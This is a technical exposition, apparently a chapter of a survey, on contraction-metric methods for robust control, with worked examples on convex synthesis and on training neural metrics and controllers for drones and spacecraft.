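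Among metrics of the form diag(p, 1), the smallest overshoot factor at rate λ is 2/(1 − λ), so the smallest gain is 2/(λ(1 − λ)). This gain is lowest at λ = 0.5, where it equals 8 and the radius is 0.40. Raising the rate to 0.9 increases the radius to 1.1. A designer who cares about wind should therefore minimise the gain.

Both radii are still far too large. In this system the true error settles at about 0.05, the size of the push. Part of the excess comes from replacing the length of d under M with its worst case √b·ε. If the push acts only on x₂, its length under diag(12, 1) is 0.05, and the radius falls to 0.125. Most of the remaining excess arises because the strip |x₁| ≤ 2 includes states where small displacements grow a lot. Despite the push, every trajectory in the strip reaches the narrower strip |x₁| ≤ 0.1 within 3.7 seconds and stays there. In that strip the identity metric contracts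 at rate 0.9 with overshoot factor 1, so the radius is 0.056. A second certificate on a smaller region can improve the bound more than any refinement of the first.

### The error of a learned controller

Suppose that a trusted controller π₀ makes a machine contract, but takes too long to compute in flight, and an engineer trains a network π to imitate it. If the input enters the dynamics linearly, dx/dt = f₀(x) + B(x)u, the loop with the network is

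dx/dt = f₀(x) + B(x)π₀ + B(x)(π − π₀).

The first two terms describe the contracting loop, and the last one is a disturbance. The matrix B converts an error in the input into an error in the motion. For the 2.59-kilogram drone, a thrust error of 0.1 newtons becomes an acceleration error of 0.04 metres per second squared. Half a metre per second away from the training data, the Lipschitz argument allows an error of up to 5.1 newtons, which becomes 2.0 metres per second squared. The tube grows in proportion to the acceleration error.

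Tsukamoto and colleagues assume that the error term is at most e₀ + e₁|x − x\*|, with a constant part e₀ and a part that grows with distance from the reference. Since |x − x\*| ≤ R/√a, the inequality for R becomes

R′ ≤ −(λ − e₁√(b/a))R + √b·(ε + e₀).

The constant part of the error widens the tube just as wind does. The growing part lowers the contraction rate to λ − e₁√(b/a), which also widens the tube because the radius is inversely proportional to the rate. Once e₁ reaches λ√(a/b), the reciprocal of the gain, the guarantee no longer holds, even without wind.

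In the two-state system this happens at e₁ = 0.115 for the constant metric and 0.056 for JᵀJ. An error with e₁ = 0.05 is within both limits, but it raises the radius for ε = 0.05 from 0.43 to 0.76 under the constant metric and from 0.90 to 8.7 under JᵀJ. The condition is only sufficient, so a loop past the limit may still be stable. But the condition cannot be improved in general, because the system dx/dt = −x has gain 1 and diverges when an error of 1.1x is added.

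Without contraction analysis, the standard bound on the distance between two solutions uses only the Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics and grows as e^(Lt). In the two-state system, L is 4.2, and for ε = 0.05 the bound is 56 after two seconds and about 19 million after five. Tsukamoto and colleagues give this bound as the guarantee for a learned controller that has not been analysed for contraction.

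An engineer can remove e₀ by design. Sun and colleagues write their controller as u\* plus a network term that is zero whenever x = x\*, so the input on the reference is correct for any network weights. Networks that approximate the metric instead of the controller also remove e₀. With the controller u = u\* − ρBᵀM(x − x\*), where ρ > 0, a metric error of at most m changes ẋ by at most ρ‖B‖²m|x − x\*|. This lowers the convergence rate, but without wind the drone still converges to the reference.

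### An imperfect model

The trusted controller itself usually comes from a model, and the real machine follows slightly different laws. The difference is again a disturbance. A learned model tends to be accurate near its training data and poor far away, so one limit on this disturbance for the whole state space would make the tube uselessly wide. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, use a limit that varies with the state and input. They know the model's error at each training point and extend it to other states and inputs by the Lipschitz argument from the first section, with L now the Lipschitz constant of the model error. Each training point gives a bound, and they take the smallest. They estimate L from further samples, so it is valid only with a stated probability.

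For a drone following a plan, this limit has a constant part and a growing part. The constant part depends on how far the plan is from the data, so a planner can shrink it by choosing routes through states near the data. The growing part increases as the actual state and input move away from the plan. If the feedback correction is at most δᵤ times the tracking error, then e₁ = L(1 + δᵤ). With L = 0.05 and δᵤ = 1, e₁ is 0.1, and a certificate with rate 0.4 and overshoot factor 3.46 still holds, but its rate falls to 0.05. With δᵤ = 2, the guarantee no longer holds. A more aggressive controller moves the input further from the data, where the model may be too inaccurate to support the certificate.

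A tube also does not guarantee that trajectories inside it converge to each other. Suppose the model is dx/dt = −x, which is contracting, and the real system has an extra term 0.002·sin(1000x). The tube radius is 0.002. At x = 0, however, the extra term has slope 2, which outweighs the model's slope of −1, so the real system is not contracting there. Trajectories that start just either side of zero settle at 0.0019 and −0.0019.

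Preciado gives a condition under which contraction itself carries over. Let the real dynamics be f(x) + d(x), where f is the model. The *slack* η is the amount by which the contraction condition holds with room to spare: the left side is at most −ηI throughout the region. Two constants describe the model error. δ₀ is the largest value of |d(x)|, and δ₁ is the largest norm of its Jacobian, which is the most that the error can change per unit of change in the state. The constant μ₁ describes how fast the metric varies. At each state, take the norms of the partial derivatives of M with respect to each state variable and form the square root of the sum of their squares; μ₁ is its largest value. The same metric then proves contraction of the real system if

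η > μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁.

The right side bounds what the error adds to the contraction condition. The extra velocity d changes dM/dt by at most μ₁δ₀. The product of the extra Jacobian with M appears twice and adds at most 2bδ₁. The certified rate for the real system is λ + (η − μ₁δ₀ − 2bδ₁)/(2b).

For a constant metric, μ₁ = 0, so the condition depends on the slope of the error but not its size. It is still strict. Under diag(12, 1) at rate 0.4, the slack is 0.083 and b = 12, so δ₁ must be below 0.0034. Accepting a lower rate loosens this limit. At rate 0.2, the same metric has a slack of 0.73, and the limit on δ₁ rises to 0.031.

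Preciado tried the condition on a trained metric for the two-state system, with η = 0.0386, b = 5.94, μ₁ = 1.87 and a quadratic model error. The proof covers errors up to δ₀ = 0.0032, and the Jacobian term uses about 85 per cent of the slack. At four times that error, the contraction condition still held at every grid point that Preciado tested, so the theorem is probably quite conservative here.

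### Why the slope of the error is hard to bound

Measurements of a machine's motion give values of the model error but leave its slope almost unconstrained. The ripple 0.002·sin(1000x) is nearly invisible in data with errors of 0.001, yet its slope reaches 2. Estimating slopes from neighbouring measurements amplifies the noise. With errors of 0.001 at points 0.01 apart, the slope can be wrong by 0.2, which is sixty times what the constant metric allows at rate 0.4.

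Preciado points out that limiting the network's Lipschitz constant does not help much either, because the error also depends on the unknown real dynamics. An engineer who also has a Lipschitz constant for the real system can add the two to estimate δ₁. In the two-state system each is about 4.2, so the sum is 8.5, more than two thousand times the allowed 0.0034. This estimate would hold even if the two functions were unrelated, so a useful value of δ₁ requires knowledge of how the real and modelled dynamics differ, for example that the only unknown is a drag coefficient within a known range.

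Preciado's test with a fitted model shows that a close fit to data can be misleading. The model was fitted to 300 noiseless samples of the two-state system, with derivatives estimated from positions 0.01 seconds before and after each sample. It matched those estimates to within about 10⁻¹⁴, but the estimates were slightly wrong, so the model reproduced their error. Preciado knew the true equations and could calculate δ₀ = 0.0005 and δ₁ = 0.00047 over the whole region. The Jacobian term used 0.0041 of the 0.005 slack and the other term used 0.0006, leaving 0.0003. The certificate therefore carried over, but this test had noiseless data, the right family of equations and the true equations for comparison.

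### Errors in the estimated state

So far the controller has used the exact state. In practice it uses an estimate x̂, which changes the input it applies by at most the controller's Lipschitz constant times |x̂ − x|. If the drone's thrust changes by up to 5 newtons for each metre per second of velocity, an error of 0.2 metres per second in the estimated velocity can change the thrust by up to 1 newton, which is an acceleration disturbance of 0.39 metres per second squared.

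Higher feedback gains therefore reduce the effect of some errors but not others. Take dx/dt = u + d with u = −kx̂, where the estimation error is at most e and the disturbance d is at most ε in magnitude. The resulting tube has radius e + ε/k. Raising k shrinks the disturbance term ε/k but leaves the estimation term e unchanged, because k multiplies the estimation error as well as the correction towards the reference.

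In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) apply this to robots that steer by camera. Their simulated car receives 48 by 48 pixel images with colour and depth. A network trained on 250,000 examples turns each image into a position and a heading. A single image does not show the car's speed, so they add an *observer*, a running simulation of the car that is corrected with the network's readings. They use a second contraction metric to prove that the observer's state converges to the car's when the readings are exact.

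The proof follows two distances, R between the car and its plan, and S between the car and its estimate, each under its own metric:

R′ ≤ −λR + L_Δ·S + √b·ε and S′ ≤ −λₛS + p.

λₛ is the observer's contraction rate, and p combines the disturbance, the network's error on clean images, and the sensor noise multiplied by the network's Lipschitz constant. L_Δ measures how strongly a wrong estimate disturbs the car. S settles below p/λₛ, and R below (√b·ε + L_Δ·p/λₛ)/λ. This is a cascade like those in the previous section, with estimation error driving tracking error. If the limit on the network's error grows with the tube's width, R also appears in the second inequality. The two distances then form a feedback connection, and the bounds settle only if the small-gain condition holds.

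Chou and colleagues reduce L_Δ by using the fact that, at any state, many inputs make the car contract towards its plan at the required rate. An input computed from a wrong estimate does harm only to the extent that it differs from the nearest of these inputs, so some wrong estimates are harmless.

The experiments also included a planner that assumed perfect knowledge of the state when it computed tubes. With the full method, the car's tracking error at the end of a run averaged 0.18 times its starting value, and a simulated drone's averaged 0.15 times. With the planner that ignored estimation error, the averages were 1.5 and 41 times. The standard deviations for that planner were several times its averages, so some runs went far worse than the typical one.

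### Random noise

Engineers often model turbulence and sensor noise as random kicks of unbounded size, so no bound ε exists. Tsukamoto and colleagues bound the average squared distance instead. If g limits the strength of the noise and the metric is constant, the average of |x − x\*|² settles below (b/a)·g²/(2λ). For diag(12, 1) and g = 0.05 this is 0.0375, a typical distance of at most 0.19. If the metric varies with the state, the contraction condition needs extra slack, which depends on the noise and on how quickly the metric's derivative changes. JᵀJ has no slack at rate 1, so it gives a noise bound only at a lower rate.

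An average squared error of at most 0.0375 also means that the chance of being more than 0.5 from the reference at any one moment is at most 0.0375/0.25, or 15 per cent. This limit does not apply to the chance of exceeding 0.5 at some point during a flight, which grows with the length of the flight. Noise that acts in every direction eventually carries the state past any fixed distance from the reference, and so out of any bounded region in which the contraction condition holds.

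### Where the bounds stop applying

A motor at its limit no longer responds to the controller, so the feedback that produced the contraction disappears. For example, the system dx/dt = x + u + d with u = −2x contracts at rate 1, and the formula gives a tube of radius 0.9 for a disturbance of size 0.9. If u cannot exceed 1 in size, a constant disturbance of 0.9 drives x from 0 to 0.5, where the input reaches its limit. From there dx/dt = x − 0.1, and x grows without bound. The formula holds for disturbances up to 0.5, because the input then stays within its limit throughout the tube. If the feedback correction is at most δᵤ times the tracking error, a planner can avoid saturation by keeping the planned input at least δᵤ times the tube radius away from the motor's limits.

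The tube must also fit inside the region where the contraction condition holds, with room for the geodesics. The planner of Chou and colleagues checks this for each piece of a route before accepting it, and also checks that the tube avoids obstacles and stays near the images the network was trained on. In tests that kept the same tube formula but dropped the checks on the contraction region and the training data, the final tracking error averaged 17 times its starting value for the car and 39 times for the drone.

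If the error grows faster than linearly with distance from the reference, the guarantee depends on where the drone starts. For an error of at most 0.1·|x − x\*|², the constant metric guarantees convergence in still air only for starting distances below 0.33. Beyond that, the error can increase the distance faster than contraction reduces it, and the inequality for R no longer bounds the distance.

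## Computing contraction metrics by convex optimization

The bounds in the previous section assume that the engineer already has a controller and a metric that fit each other. For a robot arm, the inertia matrix supplies the metric, but for most machines both have to be found. In *Control Contraction Metrics*, Manchester and Slotine (2015) showed how to make this search a *convex* program, an optimization problem in which the average of any two admissible solutions is also admissible. Standard software solves such problems reliably, whereas a nonconvex search can get stuck at a poor solution.

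### Displacements the input cannot reach

Take a machine whose input enters linearly, dx/dt = f₀(x) + B(x)u, and let the controller answer a small displacement δ with a small change δᵤ in the input. The squared length of δ then changes at the rate

d/dt (δᵀMδ) = δᵀ(dM/dt + AᵀM + MA)δ + 2δᵀMBδᵤ,

where A is the Jacobian of the right-hand side with u held fixed. If δᵤ = Kδ for some matrix of gains K, the last term contains the product of two unknowns, M and K. Two pairs (M, K) can each satisfy the contraction condition while their average violates it, so a direct search for both is not convex.

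Manchester and Slotine eliminate K. If δᵀMB is not zero, a large enough δᵤ makes the last term as negative as the designer likes. If δᵀMB is zero, the input has no effect on the length of δ, and the displacement has to shrink unaided. A *control contraction metric* (CCM) is a metric with bounds a and b that satisfies

δᵀ(dM/dt + AᵀM + MA + 2λM)δ < 0 whenever δᵀMB = 0 and δ ≠ 0,

for every state and input. Given a CCM, some feedback makes the machine converge to any feasible reference at rate λ with overshoot factor √(b/a), apart from an exception described below.

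This is a much stronger property than being able to stabilise one point. In one of their examples, dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂² + u and dx₂/dt = −6x₂ + 2x₁x₂. The feedback u = −x₁² − x₂² brings every state to the origin. But (3, √3) is also an equilibrium when u = 0, and no input can bring the system there from a state with x₂ = 0, because x₂ then stays at zero. So this system has no CCM, although it has a Lyapunov function for the origin.

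### The dual metric and the Killing condition

The CCM condition is still not convex in M, because M also decides which displacements it applies to. Manchester and Slotine therefore search for the *dual metric* W = M⁻¹ and write η = Mδ. The test δᵀMB = 0 becomes ηᵀB = 0, which does not involve the metric, and the condition becomes

ηᵀ(−dW/dt + AW + WAᵀ + 2λW)η < 0 whenever ηᵀB = 0 and η ≠ 0.

Every term in the inequality is linear in W, so if two dual metrics satisfy it at rate λ, their average does too. Control Lyapunov functions, which certify that some input can always reduce an energy, lack this property. For a nonlinear system, the set of them may not be connected.

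One obstacle remains. Both A and dW/dt depend on u, and the designer does not know u before the controller exists. If a term proportional to some input uⱼ survives in the inequality, a large uⱼ of the wrong sign violates it. The *Killing condition*, named after the mathematician Wilhelm Killing, removes these terms:

∂W/∂bⱼ = (∂bⱼ/∂x)W + W(∂bⱼ/∂x)ᵀ for each column bⱼ of B,

where ∂W/∂bⱼ is the rate at which W changes as the state moves along bⱼ. It means that motion along an input direction leaves all lengths unchanged. It is also linear in W, so the problem stays convex. When the inputs drive the last m state variables directly, with constant coefficients, it simply forbids W to depend on those variables.

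A weaker version imposes the Killing equation only on directions η with ηᵀB = 0, but the original theorem can fail under this version. Manchester and Chaffey (2017) give the counterexample dx/dt = −x + x²u with M = 1 in *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"*. The CCM condition holds everywhere, and x = 1 with u = 1 is a feasible reference. But the input has no effect at x = 0, so a trajectory that starts there never reaches the reference. The paper adds a condition that repairs the theorem. This condition holds whenever the full Killing condition does, or when the columns of B are linearly independent at every state.

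### Recovering the controller

With the Killing condition in place, the designer can look for W together with a scalar function ρ(x) that satisfies

−∂W/∂f₀ + (∂f₀/∂x)W + W(∂f₀/∂x)ᵀ − ρBBᵀ + 2λW < 0.

This inequality is linear in W and ρ, and the gain is K = −½ρBᵀM. Manchester and Slotine's system dx₁/dt = −x₁ − x₁³ + x₂², dx₂/dt = u can be worked by hand. The input does not act directly on x₁, but displacements in x₁ shrink at rate 1 or faster on their own, so the inequality has a solution with W = I for any λ below 1. For λ = 0.5 it holds with ρ = 2 + 4x₂², so a displacement δ₂ in x₂ changes the input by −(1 + 2x₂²)δ₂. A rate close to 1 requires a much larger gain. At x₂ = 1 the gain must exceed 2.5 for λ = 0.5 and 10.9 for λ = 0.9.

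The gain K answers only small displacements. For a state far from the reference, the controller finds the geodesic between them and adds up the small corrections along it:

u = u\* + ∫₀¹ K(γ(s)) γₛ(s) ds,

where γ runs from x\* to x and γₛ is its derivative. In the example W is constant, so the geodesic is a straight line and the integral has a formula, u = u\* − (x₂ − r₂) − ⅔(x₂³ − r₂³), where r₂ is the reference value of x₂. Usually no such formula exists, because K need not be the Jacobian of any function of the state. The designer could demand that it be one, but K = −½ρBᵀW⁻¹ is not linear in the unknowns, so the demand would destroy convexity. (The learned controller in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* does have this form, and so it needs no geodesic.)

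When W varies with the state, the computer has to find a new geodesic at every control step, usually by adjusting a polynomial curve until its length is smallest. *Robust Feedback Motion Planning via Contraction Theory* (Singh, Landry and colleagues, 2019) reports about 3.5 milliseconds per control step for a drone model with six state variables, within the 5 milliseconds available at 200 updates a second. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (Zhao, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2021) reports 20 to 30 milliseconds for nearly the same model with general-purpose solvers, which is too slow for that update rate. At some states two geodesics may be equally short, and the input can then jump as the computer switches between them.

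Singh and colleagues also replace the integral with a rule that takes less computation. The rate of change of the squared geodesic distance is linear in u, so requiring the distance to fall at rate 2λ gives a single linear inequality. Their controller applies the smallest correction to u\* that satisfies this inequality, and a short formula gives that correction once the geodesic is known. The theorem still holds because only displacements along the geodesic affect the distance to the reference. The correction is often much smaller than the one the integral would give.

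### Sum-of-squares programming

The conditions on W are convex, but they must hold at infinitely many states, and W can be any smooth function. The usual way to make the problem finite is to write the entries of W as polynomials with unknown coefficients and prove the inequality with *sum-of-squares programming*. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative. Finding such a sum amounts to finding a positive semidefinite matrix Q (one with vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every v) that satisfies linear equations, which is a convex problem.

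The metric diag(12, 1) from the two-state example shows what the resulting proof looks like. At rate 0.4, the contraction condition requires 14.4y₁² − 4x₁y₁y₂ + 1.2y₂² ≥ 0 for all y₁ and y₂ whenever |x₁| ≤ 2. This polynomial equals

(10/3)y₁²(4 − x₁²) + (16/15)y₁² + 1.2(y₂ − (5/3)x₁y₁)².

The last two terms are never negative, and the first is nonnegative when |x₁| ≤ 2, so the identity covers every state in the strip. Multiplying out the terms verifies the identity. The solver finds the coefficients, including the factor (10/3)y₁² that accounts for the limit on x₁.

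Aylward, Parrilo and Slotine (2008), in *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics*, used this method to search for metrics for a given system with polynomial or rational dynamics. Manchester and Slotine used it to design a controller for an unstable system with three state variables. They required the controller to match the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for linear systems, near the origin. Because the problem is convex, this only added linear constraints on W and ρ at one point, and the program took 0.4 seconds to solve. From the state (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the two controllers behaved almost identically. From (9, 9, 9), the regulator diverged, while the contraction controller brought the state back. But their W grows without limit far from the origin, so no single overshoot factor covers the whole space.

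A metric found by a sum-of-squares program proves that the system of equations given to the program is contracting. Solvers round numbers, so the inequalities need a small margin to absorb the rounding error. The system may still be contracting if the program fails, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, and a metric of higher degree might have worked.

### Planning a drone's route through obstacles

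To get a narrow tube, Singh and colleagues minimise √(b/a)/λ, the gain from the previous section. They try a range of rates λ and find the metric with the smallest b/a for each one.

Their main example is a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. It weighs 0.486 kilograms and has six state variables: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt and the rate of tilt. They measured velocity along and across the drone's body, because the propellers then act directly on only two variables, the speed along the thrust axis and the rate of tilt. Under the Killing condition, W cannot depend on those two. It doesn't need to depend on position either, since the drone obeys the same laws everywhere, so they made W a polynomial in the tilt and the sideways speed. At fourth degree, each entry has 15 coefficients, compared with 210 for a polynomial in all six variables. Each program took about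 40 seconds to solve, and the best contraction rate was 0.83 per second.

For a sideways wind that accelerates the drone by at most 0.1 metres per second squared, the position tube is an ellipse 74 centimetres by 41, around a drone with a 50-centimetre wingspan. The feedback never needs more than 0.6 newtons beyond the planned input, so a planner can reserve that much thrust. In simulation, the drone flew through a dense field of obstacles it had not seen in advance and stayed inside the tube while the wind kept changing direction. For a three-dimensional drone with ten state variables, minimising a similar bound that weighted position errors more heavily gave a position tube of about 8.8 centimetres in radius under the same wind limit. The errors stayed within the bounds in all 24 wind patterns tested on one route.

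This wind is very weak, exerting a force of 0.05 newtons on the planar drone, about the weight of a five-gram coin. The tube's radius grows in proportion to the wind, so at 1 metre per second squared the three-dimensional tube would have a radius of 88 centimetres, if it still fitted in the region where the metric is valid.

The certificate also applies to a slightly different model of the drone, because sines and cosines are not polynomials and Singh and colleagues replaced them in the contraction condition with third-order polynomial approximations. For tilts up to 45 degrees, the approximate cosine is off by up to 0.002. Multiplied by gravity, this gives an acceleration error of up to 0.02 metres per second squared, a fifth of the wind allowance. By Preciado's condition from the previous section, the proof carries over to the true equations if the contraction condition has enough slack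 to cover this error and its slope.

### A metric for each moment: CV-STEM

Tsukamoto and Chung (2020), in *Robust Controller Design for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems via Convex Optimization*, propose a method that they call CV-STEM, for convex-optimization-based steady-state tracking error minimization. It avoids geodesics by rewriting the tracking error e = x − x\* so that it obeys an equation that looks linear:

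de/dt = A(x, x\*)e + B(u − u\*).

For the system with dx₁/dt = −x₁ − x₁³ + x₂², the difference x₂² − r₂² equals (x₂ + r₂)(x₂ − r₂), so x₂ + r₂ becomes an entry of A. The cubic term factors in the same way. The factorization is exact, but A is not unique when there is more than one state variable. The correction is a gain multiplied by BᵀMe, which takes only a few multiplications once M is known.

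CV-STEM chooses M to minimise an upper bound on the steady tracking error. This problem is not convex as first stated, but multiplying W and ρ by the same constant changes neither the contraction condition nor the gain K, so the designer can fix the smallest eigenvalue of W at 1. The largest eigenvalue then equals b/a, and minimising it is a convex problem for each fixed rate λ. Under random noise, CV-STEM instead minimises a bound on the average squared error, which has more terms. For spacecraft attitude control and synchronisation, Tsukamoto and Chung report smaller errors than with a proportional-integral-derivative controller and two other standard designs.

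Tsukamoto and colleagues call CV-STEM "greedy" because it picks the best metric for the present instant without planning ahead. It also shifts computation from the geodesic to the metric, since it solves a convex program at each step of the flight. They describe control contraction metrics as more general but slower at producing the control input. Neural networks trained to reproduce the CV-STEM metrics remove the online optimization but add a learning error.

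### Metrics designed for a disturbance

Both Singh's planner and CV-STEM minimise a bound that treats every disturbance as if it acted in the worst direction. In the two-state example, accounting for the disturbance's true direction made the tube less than a third as wide. Zhao and colleagues include this kind of information in the search. The designer specifies how the disturbance w enters the dynamics and which outputs z matter, such as position and thrust. The program then minimises α, the *gain* from the disturbance to those outputs.

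A *robust control contraction metric* satisfies two inequalities for small differences δ, δ_w and δ_z in the state, the disturbance and the outputs:

d/dt (δᵀMδ) ≤ −κ·δᵀMδ + μ|δ_w|²

|δ_z|² ≤ α(κ·δᵀMδ + (α − μ)|δ_w|²)

Here κ is the rate at which the squared length shrinks without disturbance, so the contraction rate is κ/2, and μ is a constant that the program chooses. The upper inequality implies that δᵀMδ settles at or below μ|δ_w|²/κ. Substituting this bound into the lower inequality gives |δ_z|² ≤ α²|δ_w|². If the machine starts on its reference and the disturbance never exceeds w̄, the outputs stay within αw̄ of their planned values. Both conditions are convex for a fixed κ when written in terms of the dual metric.

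Zhao and colleagues prove that the optimal state tube is never wider than the one from an ordinary CCM if the input and disturbance directions satisfy the Killing condition. They tested the planar drone in wind of up to 1 metre per second squared, ten times the limit in Singh's study, and required the planner to keep each tube clear of the obstacles. The planned route took 18.0 seconds to fly with the ordinary metric and 10.1 seconds with a robust metric aimed at position and thrust, because the narrower tube fitted through gaps that were too small for the wider one. On a three-dimensional drone, the position radius was 0.32 metres for the robust metric and 0.58 metres for the ordinary one.

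The support for those two radii is weaker than the sum-of-squares proof above. For the three-dimensional drone, sum-of-squares programming was very slow and gave unsatisfactory metrics, so Zhao and colleagues instead imposed the inequalities at a grid of thrusts, tilts and rates. The inequalities are not guaranteed to hold between the grid points. The Killing condition also fails for this model, so the theorem does not guarantee that the robust tube is the narrower one.

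They also increased the simulated wind to test how conservative the 0.32-metre radius was. At six times the design wind, the position error exceeded the radius, and they conclude that the tube is not very conservative. That conclusion seems generous, since the tube may be several times wider than this wind pattern requires, although other patterns could push the drone further.

### Where convex synthesis runs out

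The programs grow quickly with the number of state variables. If the entries of the contraction condition are fourth-degree polynomials in all n state variables, the matrix Q has 168 rows for n = 6 and 1,092 rows for n = 12, and the number of unknowns rises from about 14,000 to about 600,000. A grid does not help, because ten values for each of twelve variables already make 10¹² points. The drone studies kept their programs small because the metric did not have to depend on most of the state variables. This is not possible for a machine whose dynamics change with every variable. Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics*, give this growth and the need to compute geodesics online as their reasons for training networks instead.

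The designer must also choose the degree of W and which variables it may contain. Sun and colleagues point out that this choice often decides whether the program has a solution at all, and that it must be retuned for each machine. A network inside the dynamics makes the choice harder, because a polynomial that approximates the network closely over a wide region may need a very high degree.

Their other objection is that existing programs rely on the input matrix B having rows of zeros above an invertible block, as it does for the planar drone in body coordinates. Without this structure, the Killing condition is still linear in W, but it becomes a set of differential equations that W must satisfy exactly at every state. Few polynomials of the chosen degree may satisfy them, and perhaps none of those also meet the contraction condition. A change of coordinates or inputs sometimes restores the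 structure. For the three-dimensional drone, both studies made thrust a state variable and used its rate of change as an input. This enlarges the state, and the controller can command thrust only through its rate of change.

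## Training neural metrics and controllers on sampled states

Unlike sum-of-squares programming, a neural network does not require the engineer to choose a polynomial form, and training it needs only the values and derivatives of the dynamics. However, training tests the inequalities only at sampled states, so it does not prove that they hold everywhere. The engineer can train a network to imitate metrics that a convex program has already computed, or train a metric and a controller together without a convex program.

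### Imitating metrics computed in advance

CV-STEM solves a convex program at every control step. Tsukamoto and Chung (2020), in *Neural Contraction Metrics for Robust Estimation and Control*, move this computation offline. They simulate the machine from many starting states and solve the convex program along each trajectory, using the difference between successive metrics in place of dW/dt. They repeat this for several contraction rates and keep the rate that gives the smallest error bound. Then they train a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier inputs, to reproduce the metrics from the states. In flight, the controller evaluates the network once per step.

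The network outputs the entries on and above the diagonal of an upper triangular matrix Θ, and the metric is M = ΘᵀΘ. Every positive definite matrix has exactly one factorization of this form in which the diagonal entries of Θ are positive, so these entries are enough to specify M. For six state variables, the network outputs 21 numbers instead of 36. The product ΘᵀΘ cannot have a negative eigenvalue, however inaccurate the network is.

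One test simulated a spacecraft with six state variables and eight thrusters, flying between six round obstacles under a disturbance of up to 0.15 in normalised units. The metrics had b/a = 3.01 at a contraction rate of 0.58, which gives a tube of radius 0.15 × √3.01/0.58 = 0.449. The network's controller and CV-STEM both stayed inside the tube, but a linear-quadratic regulator that ignored the disturbance did not. The network used 2 per cent more control effort than CV-STEM. The method also produces state estimators. One was tested on the Lorenz oscillator, a chaotic system with three variables, of which the sensor measures one. The network's estimator had a smaller error than an extended Kalman filter, the standard tool, under disturbances twenty times larger than those assumed in the design.

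The radius of 0.449 comes from the metrics computed offline, so it leaves out the network's error. *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues, 2021) proves that the tracking bound still holds, with a lower contraction rate, if the network's metric differs from the exact one by at most a small enough m at every state in the region. The proof keeps the exact metric as the certificate and uses the network only to compute the input. The slope of the error therefore does not matter here, although it does when a certificate computed for a model is applied to a real machine.

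The bound m is the largest error anywhere in the region, but the training loss is an average. For the spacecraft, the mean squared error was 0.00035 in normalised units, which would also result if one output in 2,900 were wrong by a whole unit and the rest were exact. The proof also requires an exact metric throughout the region, but the convex programs supply one only along the simulated trajectories. The overview treats the uniform error bound as a common assumption in this field and supports it with the observation that networks generalise well to data similar to their training data.

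*Neural Stochastic Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control and Estimation* (2020) extends the method to systems with random noise and lets the designer penalize large feedback gains in the convex program.

### Training the metric and the controller together

Sun and colleagues' method, C3M (Certified Control using Contraction Metric), avoids the convex programs and applies to systems with known equations dx/dt = f₀(x) + B(x)u. Each training sample consists of a state x, a reference state x\* and a reference input u\*, all drawn at random from fixed ranges. Training requires no simulation because the contraction condition depends only on values at a single instant.

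The dual metric has the form

W(x) = C(x)ᵀC(x) + wI,

where a small network with 128 hidden units outputs the square matrix C(x), and w is a constant that the designer sets, here 0.1. The product CᵀC has no negative eigenvalues, so W ≥ wI for any network weights. Since M is the inverse of W, this gives the upper metric bound b = 1/w = 10 before training starts. The controller is

u = u\* + K₂·tanh(K₁(x − x\*)),

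where two more networks compute the matrices K₁ and K₂ from x and x\*, and tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. On the reference, x − x\* is zero, so the controller returns exactly u\* whatever the weights are.

The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, has four terms. The main one penalises violations of the contraction condition for the closed loop,

dM/dt + (A + BK)ᵀM + M(A + BK) + 2λM < 0,

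where K is the Jacobian of the controller with respect to x. Another penalises any eigenvalue of W above 10, which keeps the lower metric bound a near 0.1 and the overshoot factor near 10 or below. The other two are the conditions on a control contraction metric from the previous section. One requires displacements that the input cannot reach to shrink unaided, and the other is the Killing condition, restricted to those displacements. These two auxiliary terms depend only on W and not on the controller.

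For the planar drone and other machines with the same block structure in B, the designer can choose a form of W that satisfies the Killing condition automatically, then drop the Killing term. Manchester and Chaffey found a counterexample for the restricted Killing condition, but it is not a problem here because the main term is evaluated on the actual closed loop.

Three of the four terms need a number that measures how far a matrix S is from being positive semidefinite. Sun and colleagues draw N random vectors pᵢ of length 1 and compute

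L(S) = (1/N)·Σ max(0, −pᵢᵀSpᵢ).

Their paper prints "min" instead of "max", and the 2021 overview repeats the misprint. With "min", a violated inequality would add nothing to the loss, while a satisfied one would lower the loss further as its slack grew.

Even in its correct form, the penalty can miss a violation at a state it samples. Suppose S has one eigenvalue of −0.1 and all its others are 1. With two state variables, about one random direction p in five gives a negative value of pᵀSp. With nine, only about one in 50,000 does, because nearly every random direction has a large component along the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. Computing the eigenvalues at a state is therefore a more reliable check for violations than a loss of zero there.

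### Why the main penalty is not enough

The auxiliary terms helped training in practice, although in principle the main term is enough because the condition it tests implies convergence. When Sun and colleagues trained with the main term alone, the loss stayed high and only about 1 per cent of samples satisfied the condition. Adding the auxiliary terms raised this to about 100 per cent.

*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the metric and controller being multiplied together in the main condition. Early in training the controller is poor, so the main term gives little indication of which metrics could ever work. The auxiliary terms push training towards metrics that some controller can use, regardless of the current one.

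The auxiliary terms do not have to reach zero. They require contraction under arbitrarily large inputs, but a real machine's inputs are limited, so a valid pair of metric and controller may violate them. They can also be impossible to satisfy. In a simple model of a car whose inputs are speed and turning rate, f₀ is zero, so the requirement on unreachable displacements becomes 2λW < 0 in those directions, which no positive definite W can meet. With zero input the car stands still, so a sideways displacement cannot shrink. Sun and colleagues report that training on this model with the main term alone gave a poor controller. They instead used a four-variable model in which speed is part of the state and stays between 1 and 2.

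### The 2020 benchmarks

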